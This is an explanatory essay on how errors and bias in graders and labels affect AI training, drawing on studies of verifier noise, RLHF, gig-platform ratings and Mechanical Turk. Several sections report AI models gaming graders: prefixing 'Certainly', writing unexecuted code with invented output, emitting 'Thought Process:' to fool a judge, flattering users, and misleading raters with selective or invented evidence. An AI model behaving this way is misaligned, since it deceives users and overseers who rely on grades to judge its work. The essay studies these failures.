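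Grading errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so training settles closer to that model and the loss can become permanent. *Noise-corrected GRPO* describes this effect and corrects for it by estimating the two error rates and adjusting the training. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. Measuring graders' error rates is therefore useful even to a developer who never corrects a label, provided the errors are random.

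*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports more encouraging results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems and reversed the test results for every answer in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the model finished within one point of a model trained without these errors, and with 30% it finished two points behind. The confidence interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a moderate loss is possible.

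Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every weight in it. With 20% of groups reversed, four steps in five push forwards and one pushes backwards by the same amount, leaving 60% of the original push. Errors in individual answers seemed to do more damage. At a 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they reversed the results of single answers and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, compared with 0.900 with no errors. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

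Plesner and colleagues also drew new grading errors each time the model returned to a problem. A problem with reversed grades on one pass would usually have correct grades on the next, so the model never had a stable mistake to learn. Real graders and answer keys, however, tend to repeat their mistakes.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted repeatable mistakes in a verifier. Their models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they knew the true answers and could track real accuracy alongside the reward.

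Repeatable false negatives did little lasting harm when the model could avoid them. One faulty verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then improved almost as well as they would have with an accurate verifier. Another verifier rejected correct answers in English, and Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned to answer in Chinese.

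False positives were much more harmful. With a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. With one that accepted any answer containing "python", it fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues read the outputs to find out why the effects differed so much. In the first case, the model put "Certainly" in front of sensible working. Every answer then earned the full reward, so all the weights were zero and training no longer improved the model. In the second case, the model wrote something that looked like a Python program, did not run it, and made up the output, so each reward for "python" also rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

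The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict any of this. Few answers may contain the trigger at first, so a reviewer who sampled grades before training could find hardly any mistakes. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and its false positive rate climbed to nearly 100% by about step 50. Accepting near misses on both sides of the right answer only stopped progress, whereas accepting them on only one side led to collapse, even though the error rate was strictly lower. The model also did not learn to exploit every error. When a trigger word earned the false reward only half the time, the incentive was too weak for the model to learn to use it.

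These are artificial faults in a simple task, but similar failures have happened with ordinary AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In experiments with another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, and most of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong entries in an answer key seemed to hardly matter in a 2025 study, even though they are also repeatable and so ought to do serious harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several deliberately useless rewards. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. Keys filled with wrong answers brought the model within 5% of its accuracy with correct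 keys.

Shao and colleagues explain this by habits the model already had. Before training, it wrote code, without running it, in 65% of its solutions, and useless rewards raised this to more than 90%. The researchers attribute the rise to clipping, which limits the size of each training update and, as a side effect, favours answers the model already tends to give. The useless rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and the researchers warn against relying on Qwen alone.

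Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had built from the Qwen model's apparent mistakes. Zhu and Kang read 20 at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised the right answer in a different notation.

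Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every correct answer it could find for each problem, a program compared these with the supposedly wrong keys, and GPT-5 judged the keys that didn't match. They read 100 of the verdicts by hand, added the mistakes they found to the judge's instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample. The last 100 verdicts contained no mistakes, though the error rate could still be up to about 3%. The check removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys because they were correct, which left 12,769 problems.

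Trained on the verified wrong keys, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Keys made of random numbers did far more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training.

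The wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes, so its new answers often matched them. During training it earned 149% more reward than it did with correct keys, but it learned less mathematics. This is the case shown in the last row of the eight-answer table, repeated over thousands of questions.

Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms that might have coped with the errors. With half of the keys wrong, all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO on clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO on the same bad data. One corrects for known error rates, but it failed although Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, probably because it assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, whereas a wrong key concentrates them on one question. Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with the optimistic ones in a similar way, arguing that random flips mostly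 slow learning, while keys that repeat the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes.

Some of the findings in *Spurious Rewards* hold despite this criticism. The 21.4-point gain came from random rewards, which use no answer key, so mistakes in the keys cannot explain it. Even with verified wrong keys, Zhu and Kang's model did better than before training when it had one attempt at each problem. The theory predicts a decline instead, because a wrong key rejects every right answer and makes J negative. The model may simply have learned to present its answers properly. When it had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

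Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. One possibility is that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Zhu and Kang guarded against this by including two competitions held after the model's release.

Shao and colleagues last revised their paper on 25 February 2026, before Zhu and Kang's paper appeared in March, so the revision is not a reply to it. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, a later summary from Bridgewater AIA Labs, doesn't mention a reply. Bridgewater, an investment firm, sponsored Zhu and Kang's work, and Kang is affiliated with it.

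### Correcting what people wrote

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to a human reviewer's work because nobody had planted the errors. They randomly sampled 600 items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with the database queries that answer them. One researcher proposed a correction to each faulty item and a second checked it, with a third brought in the two times they disagreed. In total, 372 items (62%) were corrected.

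Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected items. The test questions came from a corrected version of the benchmark, so the models did not gain merely by matching one group's idea of a good query. The algorithm that adjusts for known error rates again did worse than training on the corrected items, by 5.1 to 16.3 points.

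This is good evidence that a careful second review can improve a trained model, at least when the labels are very bad. Most datasets probably contain far fewer errors, and the mathematics experiment suggests that correcting an answer key with 10% errors would gain only about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang's reviewers also reread every item, so we can't infer from the result how many of the errors an appeal process would have found. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that both of their tasks have answers that a program can check. They did not test open-ended conversation, where a reviewer can't check an answer by querying a database.

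### When approval is the reward

In open-ended conversation, the grade often depends mainly on whether somebody liked the answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

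OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was testing the update with the same kind of signal that had helped train it. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, both the reward in training and the score in the trial rise, and the trial score appears to confirm the reward.

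Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers could object, but they had no stated grounds for doing so, and OpenAI had no rule for how to act on their objections. The company has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind, even when the user trials look good.

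OpenAI's account is unusually frank, but it can't establish how much of the flattery came from the clicks, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also called its assessment an early one. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Approval can also mislead when graders are trying hard to be accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid the graders more for correct judgments and compared those judgments with the true answers. Readers had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and programmers had ten minutes to test a program.

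Human raters approved the models' work more often after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 points depending on the experiment, but the work was hardly any more correct. In one question-answering experiment, the raters' false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% because the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, the false positive rate rose by 18.3 points, and the programs became harder to read.

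Researchers who later tried to build on this work found serious problems in the code. It cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the question-answering model usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score only how convincing the argument sounded. When the researchers reran the training, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions and argued for it.

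They then repaired one of the three experiments. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed the passage, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning explains part of the difference from the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters or repair the programming experiment, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short. They accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead, but they think the original study greatly overstates the effect in normal training.

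Separate evidence suggests that graders are less accurate when they judge stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key that rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the models writing them became stronger, falling from 68% to 17%. A grader's accuracy measured before training may therefore overstate its accuracy by the end of training.

The 2024 study's first author replied that cutting off long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitated a rater with no time to read it. Such raters certainly exist, and they can reward only an answer that sounds right. A second reviewer will make the same mistake without the passage and enough time to read it.

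## Choosing a rating scale and a cut-off

Giving a second reviewer time and the full text won't correct the reviewer's own bias if it is too small to notice in any one judgment. Gig platforms offer some of the best evidence on such small biases, because they average many customers' scores and cut a worker's pay or access when the average falls below a threshold. AI developers similarly average graders' scores and train only on the answers that score high enough.

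### How stars decide a driver's access

Uber passengers can rate their driver from one to five stars after a trip, and the driver's rating is the average of the last 500 scores. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), drivers can lose access to some or all of the platform if their average falls below their city's minimum. Uber (2023) set the minimum at 4.5 in Minneapolis–St Paul and called it the lowest in the country. A driver who got four stars from every passenger would fall below that minimum, although many of those passengers would have meant four stars as praise.

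Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminating Tastes*, studied this system through interviews and drivers' online forums. Some drivers reported getting low ratings because of high prices, faulty navigation, or refusing to carry more people than the car had seat belts. Drivers also had to keep a high rating to receive the guaranteed hourly rates that Uber sometimes offered.

Rosenblat and colleagues argue that passengers' racial bias could affect drivers in the same way. A company that may not dismiss workers because of their race can still dismiss them for a low average rating, even if customers' prejudice lowered it. The researchers thought this likely because studies had found racial bias in online markets and in managers' appraisals, but they couldn't measure it at Uber because only the company had the data.

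They also point out that a star rating records how satisfied a customer was, so there is "no correct or most accurate rating" for a trip. A passenger who enjoyed the trip less because of prejudice and gave four stars has accurately reported their satisfaction. An appeal claiming that the rating is false would fail, even if the passenger would have given another driver five stars.

### A gap of 0.07 stars

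Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles measured a bias of this kind in a 2025 *Nature* study. According to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*, a platform that sends workers to do home repairs in the United States and Canada gave them records of 100,759 jobs and 69,971 ratings. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. Rotman School of Management's *When star ratings turn sour* reports that white workers got five stars 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%.

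The platform used these averages to set each worker's share of the revenue from later jobs. White and non-white workers' ratings differed by only 1.5%, but the researchers estimated that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. As Franklin explains, a drop of a tenth of a star or less could move someone into a lower pay bracket.

The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change, and asked customers whether they would use the worker again. The racial gap in top ratings virtually disappeared. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* gives the new rates of positive ratings as 95.9% for white workers and 95.4% for non-white workers. Workers who joined after the switch earned the same for the same job, whatever their race.

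A coarser scale can also hide real differences in quality, so these records alone don't prove that the stars were biased. The follow-up experiments in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* address this problem by having participants rate identical work by white and non-white workers. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low star ratings, but this attitude had less effect on thumbs ratings. Some participants used five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among the participants most reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality, those given this instruction rated non-white workers higher than those who used the stars without it. The question raters are asked therefore seems to matter, as well as the number of steps on the scale.

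Part of the improvement may come from where the line between ratings falls. Suppose customers' impressions of the work follow a bell curve, and bias lowers their impression of non-white workers by a fixed amount. A drop of 0.15 standard deviations would lower the share of five-star ratings from 86.9% to 83.4%. On the thumbs scale, the same drop would lower the share of thumbs-up ratings from 95.9% to 94.4%, because fewer jobs are close to the line between good and bad. The gap would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.5 even if customers stayed as biased as before. The reported gap on the thumbs scale was 0.5 points, so the rest of the improvement would have to come from customers judging differently, or from chance.

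The researchers studied only male workers and call for replication. But customers also seem to rate workers unequally outside the platform they studied. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes evidence that customers of an American restaurant chain may discriminate by race and gender.

### What a cut-off does to a small gap

Any worker's average rating varies by luck. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.6 / √100, or 0.06. Suppose a platform removes everyone whose average is below 4.7. A worker whose true average is 4.79 is 1.5 standard deviations above the cut-off and falls below it about 7% of the time. A worker whose true average is 4.72 is only a third of a standard deviation above it and falls below it about 37% of the time. If the two do equally good work, customers'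 bias has made the second worker more than five times as likely to lose the job.

The spread and the cut-offs here are illustrative, but they show how the effect of the same gap changes with the platform's choices.

| Cut-off | Ratings averaged | Chance of removal at 4.79 | Chance of removal at 4.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 | 100 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 4.70 | 100 | 7% | 37% |
| 4.70 | 500 | Below 0.1% | 23% |
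| 4.75 | 100 | 25% | 69% |
| 4.75 | 500 | 7% | 87% |

With a cut-off of 4.75, going from 100 ratings to 500 makes the worker with a true average of 4.79 less likely to fall below the cut-off and the worker with a true average of 4.72 more likely to.

A cut-off of 4.6 does almost no harm in the example because both workers are well above it. But real workers differ in skill, and someone who would average 4.64 without bias will fall below the cut-off, to 4.57, with it. A platform with several pay brackets has several cut-offs, so more of its workers are close to one.

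The thumbs scale does better in a similar calculation. If the platform removed anyone with fewer than 93 positive ratings out of 100, it would remove about 5% of workers with a true rate of 95.9% and 9% of those with 95.4%. These shares are still unequal, but much closer than 7% and 37%.

### Why an appeal misses it

At the rates on the home-repair platform, a non-white worker with 100 ratings would have about 17 below five stars, and a white worker about 13. If their work is equally good, bias accounts for roughly three or four of the 17 low ratings. An appeal would have to identify which ones. Each customer can say that the work was good but not perfect, and a reviewer who looks at all 17 may well find every one reasonable. Uber drivers have even less evidence for an appeal, since they can't see which passenger gave which rating.

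Platforms have ways to remove unfair ratings. Uber excludes scores from riders who consistently give low ratings, and scores where the feedback concerns something outside the driver's control. In the UK, Uber requires riders to give a reason for any rating of four stars or fewer. Lyft announced in 2018 that it would ask for a reason for any rating below five stars and drop the lowest rating in every 100 rides (Fortune, 2018).

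A stated reason gives an appeal something to check, and dropping the lowest score protects a driver from one angry passenger. But neither helps against a passenger who gives white drivers five stars and everyone else four. That passenger isn't consistently negative, and can always give the conversation or the music as the reason. Dropping a one-star rating from each of the workers with averages of 4.79 and 4.72 raises their averages to 4.83 and 4.76, and the gap is still 0.07.

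Detecting a bias this small requires comparing groups of ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, an analyst needs about 1,150 independent ratings from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.07 at the usual 5% significance level. The platform has that many, but an Uber driver's average covers at most 500 ratings.

Thomas Liu's lawsuit shows how difficult the comparison is for an outsider. Uber deactivated Liu, an Asian driver, in 2015 when his average rating fell below 4.6, and he later sued for racial discrimination. His lawyers emailed about 20,000 drivers to ask whether Uber had deactivated them because of their star ratings. Among those who replied, 17.4% of white drivers said yes, compared with 24.1% of Black drivers and 24.6% of Asian drivers.

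In *Thomas Liu v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case, partly because the survey used the wrong denominator. It quoted the trial judge's example of 100 white and 100 Black drivers, in which Uber removes five from each group for low ratings. If Uber also removes 15 white and five Black drivers for other reasons, low ratings account for 25% of the white removals and 50% of the Black ones, although both groups had the same 5% risk of being removed for low ratings. The survey question had also confused people, since more than half of those who answered no and replied to a follow-up had never lost access.

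The statistical criticism is sound, but only Uber could easily have done the comparison properly. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, made a similar objection in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), which urged the court to rehear the case. It argued that the court seemed to demand termination statistics known only to Uber before Liu had any chance to obtain them. Seattle avoids the problem by forbidding companies to deactivate workers solely because of aggregate customer ratings (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2025).

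### Keeping and dropping a model's answers

Suppose three graders score each of a model's answers from one to five, and the developer trains only on answers that get three fives. Each grader gives a five to 86.9% of answers with a warm tone and to 83.4% of equally correct answers with a dry one. The developer then keeps 66% of the warm answers and 58% of the dry ones. If the model wrote equal numbers of each, 53% of the training answers are warm. After five rounds, if each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on, the share of warm answers rises to 65%. Rereading a single rejected answer would hardly reveal the problem, because four out of five is a defensible score for a dry answer.

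The developer is in a much better position than Liu's lawyers. It has every label, so it can calculate what share of all dry answers it dropped, a figure the survey couldn't provide. It can also run an experiment that would be impossible with a taxi ride. If it adds a soothing opening to a random half of the answers and sends the two versions to different graders, any consistent difference in the scores comes from the opening. Because a paid grader may score thousands of answers, the developer can also test graders one at a time, while most passengers rate too few drivers for that.

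Once the developer has measured the gap, correcting single labels is a poor remedy. The developer could instead add the average difference back to the scores of dry answers, or give less weight to the most biased graders. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest similar adjustments for drivers, but warn that these involve a moral judgment about which preferences should count. A preference for a warm tone is an error only if the graders' role is to judge something else, such as medical accuracy. An individual objection can still help if it leads the developer to measure the gap.

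### Two steps or seven

The home-repair study seems to support coarse scales, but there is also evidence for fine ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on labellers' full grades, using seven steps from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", instead of reducing the grades to wins and losses.

Let s be the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The method learns a set of boundaries, ζ, that divide the possible values of s into grades:

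P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ζ_k − s))

The probability of a grade is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. Suppose "slightly better" lies between boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5. If the reward model scores the answers 1 point apart, that grade has a probability of 24%. At 4 points apart, the probability falls to 5%, so training pulls the scores closer together. The ordinary Bradley–Terry method treats the same label as a plain win, with a probability of 73% at 1 point and 98% at 4, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

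Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two methods on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The graded model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, and the ordinary model 433. When the graded model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 0.5 points higher on average, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model. The researchers conclude that graded preferences produce better calibrated reward models, whose mistakes are mostly by small margins.

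The lower error count is good evidence for keeping the grades, although this comparison used only one base model and one dataset. The smaller margins are harder to interpret because reward scores have no fixed unit, and the graded method includes a penalty that keeps its boundaries, and so probably its scores, from growing. A developer who got smaller scores could also optimise harder and lose some of the benefit. Dividing each model's margins by its usual gap between good and bad answers would make the comparison fairer.

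The researchers also tested the method with faulty labels. Shifting labels by one step hardly changed accuracy, even when every label was shifted, because the learned boundaries can move to compensate. A grader who is always slightly too generous therefore does little harm. But the same boundaries apply to every pair of answers, so they can't compensate for a grader who is generous only to warm answers. Botelho and colleagues found this kind of bias, which the tests of shifted and random labels don't cover.

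The two studies also differ in that Botelho and colleagues changed the question people answered, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues kept the same seven-step question and changed how a model learned from the answers.

The two-step scales also differ from each other. A thumbs up or down separates acceptable from unacceptable work, and few jobs fall near that line. A choice between A and B has its dividing line where the two answers are equally good, so a slight bias can decide the result. If a warm tone improves graders' impressions by the same 0.15 standard deviations as in the earlier calculation, and their impressions of the two answers vary independently, the warm answer will win about 54% of choices between equally good answers. Each of those wins counts as much as a win over a dangerous answer. If graders can mark "slightly better" or "about the same", the reward model's training data can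 at least show that the choice was close.

The home-repair study therefore gives some support for asking whether each answer is acceptable, but little for reducing graded comparisons to clicks. Even a thumbs scale can reward flattery, as OpenAI believes it did with GPT-4o. And when nearly every answer is acceptable, a thumbs up does little to show which is better. Botelho and colleagues suggest asking several yes-or-no questions where more detail matters. For the warfarin answer, these might be "Does it mention bleeding?" and "Does it suggest a safer painkiller?"

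A developer could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly assigns graders to one of four tasks: choosing between A and B, using the seven-step scale, marking each answer acceptable or not, or answering several yes-or-no questions. Each group would have the same amount of time and grade the same answers, some of which would appear in both warm and dry versions with identical content. The developer would then train a reward model on each set of labels. Training another on the seven-step labels reduced to wins and losses would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the training method.

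The most important results would be how often each reward model gives a higher score to the answer that pharmacists have confirmed is better, and how much a warm tone raises the score of the same answer, as a fraction of the model's usual gap between right and wrong answers. If the seven-step scale did better on both, developers should use it. If it improved accuracy but also rewarded warmth more, the choice would depend on how hard the developer planned to optimise, because that would determine how much training amplified the effect of warmth.

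## Accepting or rejecting the graders' own work

Developers who pay people to grade a model's answers also have to decide which labels to accept. If they reject good labels, they lose data and may drive away the careful graders who produced it. They usually train a model on any careless labels they accept.

Amazon Mechanical Turk had both problems. Customers, called requesters, posted small tasks on the site, and workers did them for a few cents or dollars each. Kauffman (2026) recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. Their tasks included AI training, and many of them, like Kauffman, relied on the site as a full-time job. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

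### One rejection from start to finish

Suppose a requester offered ten cents for choosing between the two warfarin answers, and a worker read both and chose the one that warns about bleeding. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the work before the site approved it automatically. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the company took no part in the decision.

CloudResearch's *Rejecting workers*, a guide for researchers who used the site, points out that requesters did not pay for work they rejected. The worker lost the ten cents, but the requester still owned the submitted work, so a dishonest requester could collect labels for free.

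The rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Many requesters admitted only workers above 95% or 98%, and Amazon warned that rejections could limit the number and type of tasks available to a worker later. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) found that about 38% of the tasks it analysed set a condition on the approval rate.

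Suppose requesters had approved 990 of the worker's first 1,000 tasks, a rate of 99%. Eleven more rejections would push the rate below 98%. Twenty would bring it to 97.1%, and the worker would then need 480 approvals in a row to get back to 98%.

The only remedy Amazon's FAQs gave workers was to write to the requester, through a form that disclosed the worker's name and email address. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only work that clearly showed no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalize workers for misreading a task or following unclear instructions. But this was a recommendation, and the requester who had rejected the work also judged the worker's objection.

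A requester who changed their mind could reverse the rejection, which paid the worker and updated the worker's record, as Amazon explained to requesters. Amazon allowed this only for work submitted in the last 30 days, so a rejection on day 29 left the worker one day to contest it. (CloudResearch's guide counts the 30 days from the rejection instead.)

Few workers would have objected just to recover ten cents. At the median wage of about $2 an hour that Hara and colleagues measured, five minutes spent writing a message was worth 17 cents. TurkerView is a site where workers review requesters. Its post *Building Bridges* reports that workers often had to gather the evidence themselves, and some had to teach the requester how to reverse a rejection. TurkerView built a form that turned an objection into a case file and prepared a message to the requester with a link to the file. This made objecting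 easier, but requesters still reviewed their own decisions.

Other platforms have similar rules. CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* gives the procedure for rejected submissions on Connect, the company's platform for research studies. A rejection affects the participant's quality score, and CloudResearch recommends first messaging the researcher, who can reverse the rejection.

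### Rejecting everyone at once

Some requesters rejected whole batches, which hurt careful and careless workers alike. A requester called AI Insights did this in August 2022. Turkopticon, a workers' group, reports in *On the AI insights Issue, We’re not Able to Make any Retroactive Changes* that Amazon staff agreed the rejections were unfair. The group blames an error in the requester's code. Some workers later told Turkopticon that the requester's rejections had been overturned and their approval rate had risen from 5% to 9%. That rate would still exclude them from any task with a 95% cut-off.

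This account comes only from the workers, but it fits what they said about a later case in Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real*. In that case, some workers had their rejections reversed, some found that their work had vanished from the record, and others saw no change, and nobody told them why.

In Turkopticon's *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, a petition that reached 1,000 signatures, workers asked Amazon to cap the rejections that could count against them when a requester rejected everything, suggesting ten a day as an example. Ten rejections would leave the worker with 990 approvals at 98.02%, just above the cut-off. The cap would protect workers without anyone having to decide which rejections were wrong, so it would not make the labels any more accurate.

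Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021), in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*, blame some mass rejections on requesters who write poor instructions, get bad data and then refuse to pay for it. Of the 56 language tasks they examined from one week in August 2021, 15 (27%) had faulty instructions, usually because the requester had explained only some of the answer categories. According to workers' reviews, 10 of 72 requesters had rejected some work, and four of those had rejected more than a quarter of it. Huynh and colleagues did not check whether the requesters who rejected work had also written the faulty instructions, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

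If they are right, objections could improve the labels as well as the workers' pay. Suppose a task asks which warfarin answer is "better" without mentioning safety, and some workers choose the friendlier one. If the requester rejects their work and posts the task again, the same mixture of answers will come back. A worker who objects and quotes the instructions shows the requester what to fix.

### What a 0.6% rejection rate leaves out

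Individual rejections were rare. Hara and colleagues used a browser plug-in to log 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. Requesters rejected 6,306 (0.6%) of the 1,029,162 tasks for which the plug-in captured a verdict.

Workers may have kept the rejection rate low by giving up on risky tasks. They could return a task unfinished without harming their approval rate, and they returned 12.8% of the tasks in the analysis. Hara and colleagues cite a 2016 study by McInnis and co-authors, which found that workers feared rejection because a poor approval rate could exclude them from tasks or get them banned. If one in 20 returned tasks would have been rejected, the rejection rate would have been about twice as high without the returns. But the plug-in did not record why workers returned tasks, and they may often have had other reasons, such as a broken page or dull work.

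The low rate also doesn't show that the work was good, since Hara and colleagues had no correct answers to compare it with. Some approvals may have come from requesters who never looked at the work and let the 30 days run out.

### Approving bad work to avoid complaints

Requesters also had a reason to approve work they knew was bad. In *Boomerang*, a study of reputation on these platforms, Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) point out that many requesters never rejected anything because they did not want to deal with complaints. If a complaint takes five minutes to answer and the requester's time costs $30 an hour, each complaint costs $2.50. Rejecting ten-cent labels then saves money only if fewer than one rejection in 25 leads to a complaint. Making rejections easier to appeal can therefore make requesters more lenient, unless they also lose something by approving bad work.

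When this happens, approval rates no longer indicate the quality of work. Gaikwad and colleagues cite evidence that workers' rates were often above 97% whatever the quality of their work. They also cite Horton and Golden's research on rating inflation, in which people round ratings up because they fear retaliation or don't want to harm someone's chances of work. Keeping ratings private reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

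Gaikwad and colleagues tried to make inflated ratings backfire on the people who gave them. In their system, also called Boomerang, workers whom a requester rates highly get first access to that requester's next tasks. A requester who overrates a bad worker is therefore likely to get more bad work.

They tested this with 35 requesters, who rated workers and later made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three workers. With ordinary ratings, requesters gave the top mark to an average of 15.2 workers out of 21, and their ratings predicted 3.9 of the ten choices, compared with 3.3 for guessing. With Boomerang, they gave 8.7 top marks, and their ratings predicted 4.6 choices. This is a real improvement, but the ratings were still wrong about more than half of the choices.

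A second experiment resembles accepting or rejecting labels more closely. Twelve requesters decided whether to accept or reject workers' answers to 24 small writing tasks that the researchers had already marked as correct or incorrect. Half of the requesters learned that workers would see how often they rejected people with similar ratings. This gave them a reason to judge accurately, since rejecting good work would drive good workers away and approving everything would attract careless ones. These requesters' decisions matched the researchers' marks 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the other requesters.

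Each group had only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The accuracy figure also combines wrongful rejections with wrongful approvals, so the requesters may have improved at avoiding only one of them. Still, a buyer of reward labels could cheaply try something similar by using each reviewer's verdicts to decide who labels the next batch that reviewer checks.

### Screening by agreement with the majority

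In 2026 Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues ran into inflated approval rates while preparing *Brexit Means Brexit*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, with eight workers per post. They admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. Test batches had led them to expect about 80% of labels to match the majority, but in the first two full batches only 75% and 71% did. A few very active workers had labelled posts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed rule. Rizoiu and colleagues suggest these workers kept their high approval rates because requesters are reluctant to reject work.

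Graders who click at random without reading would only weaken the signal in the reward labels. Graders who follow a fixed rule could do more harm. They can see which answer is longer without reading either one, and always picking it would bias the labels toward longer answers.

Rizoiu and colleagues screened workers by how often they agreed with the majority of the others. They flagged anyone below 25% and had other workers relabel the posts the flagged workers had labeled, which raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches they admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and at least 50% agreement.

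The rise in agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing people who disagree with the majority raises agreement whether or not the majority is right. The screening could also miss careless workers. With three categories, someone who clicks at random agrees with the majority about a third of the time, which is above the first threshold. About 78% of the posts in the final dataset were "neither", so someone who always chose that label without reading would easily pass the second threshold as well.

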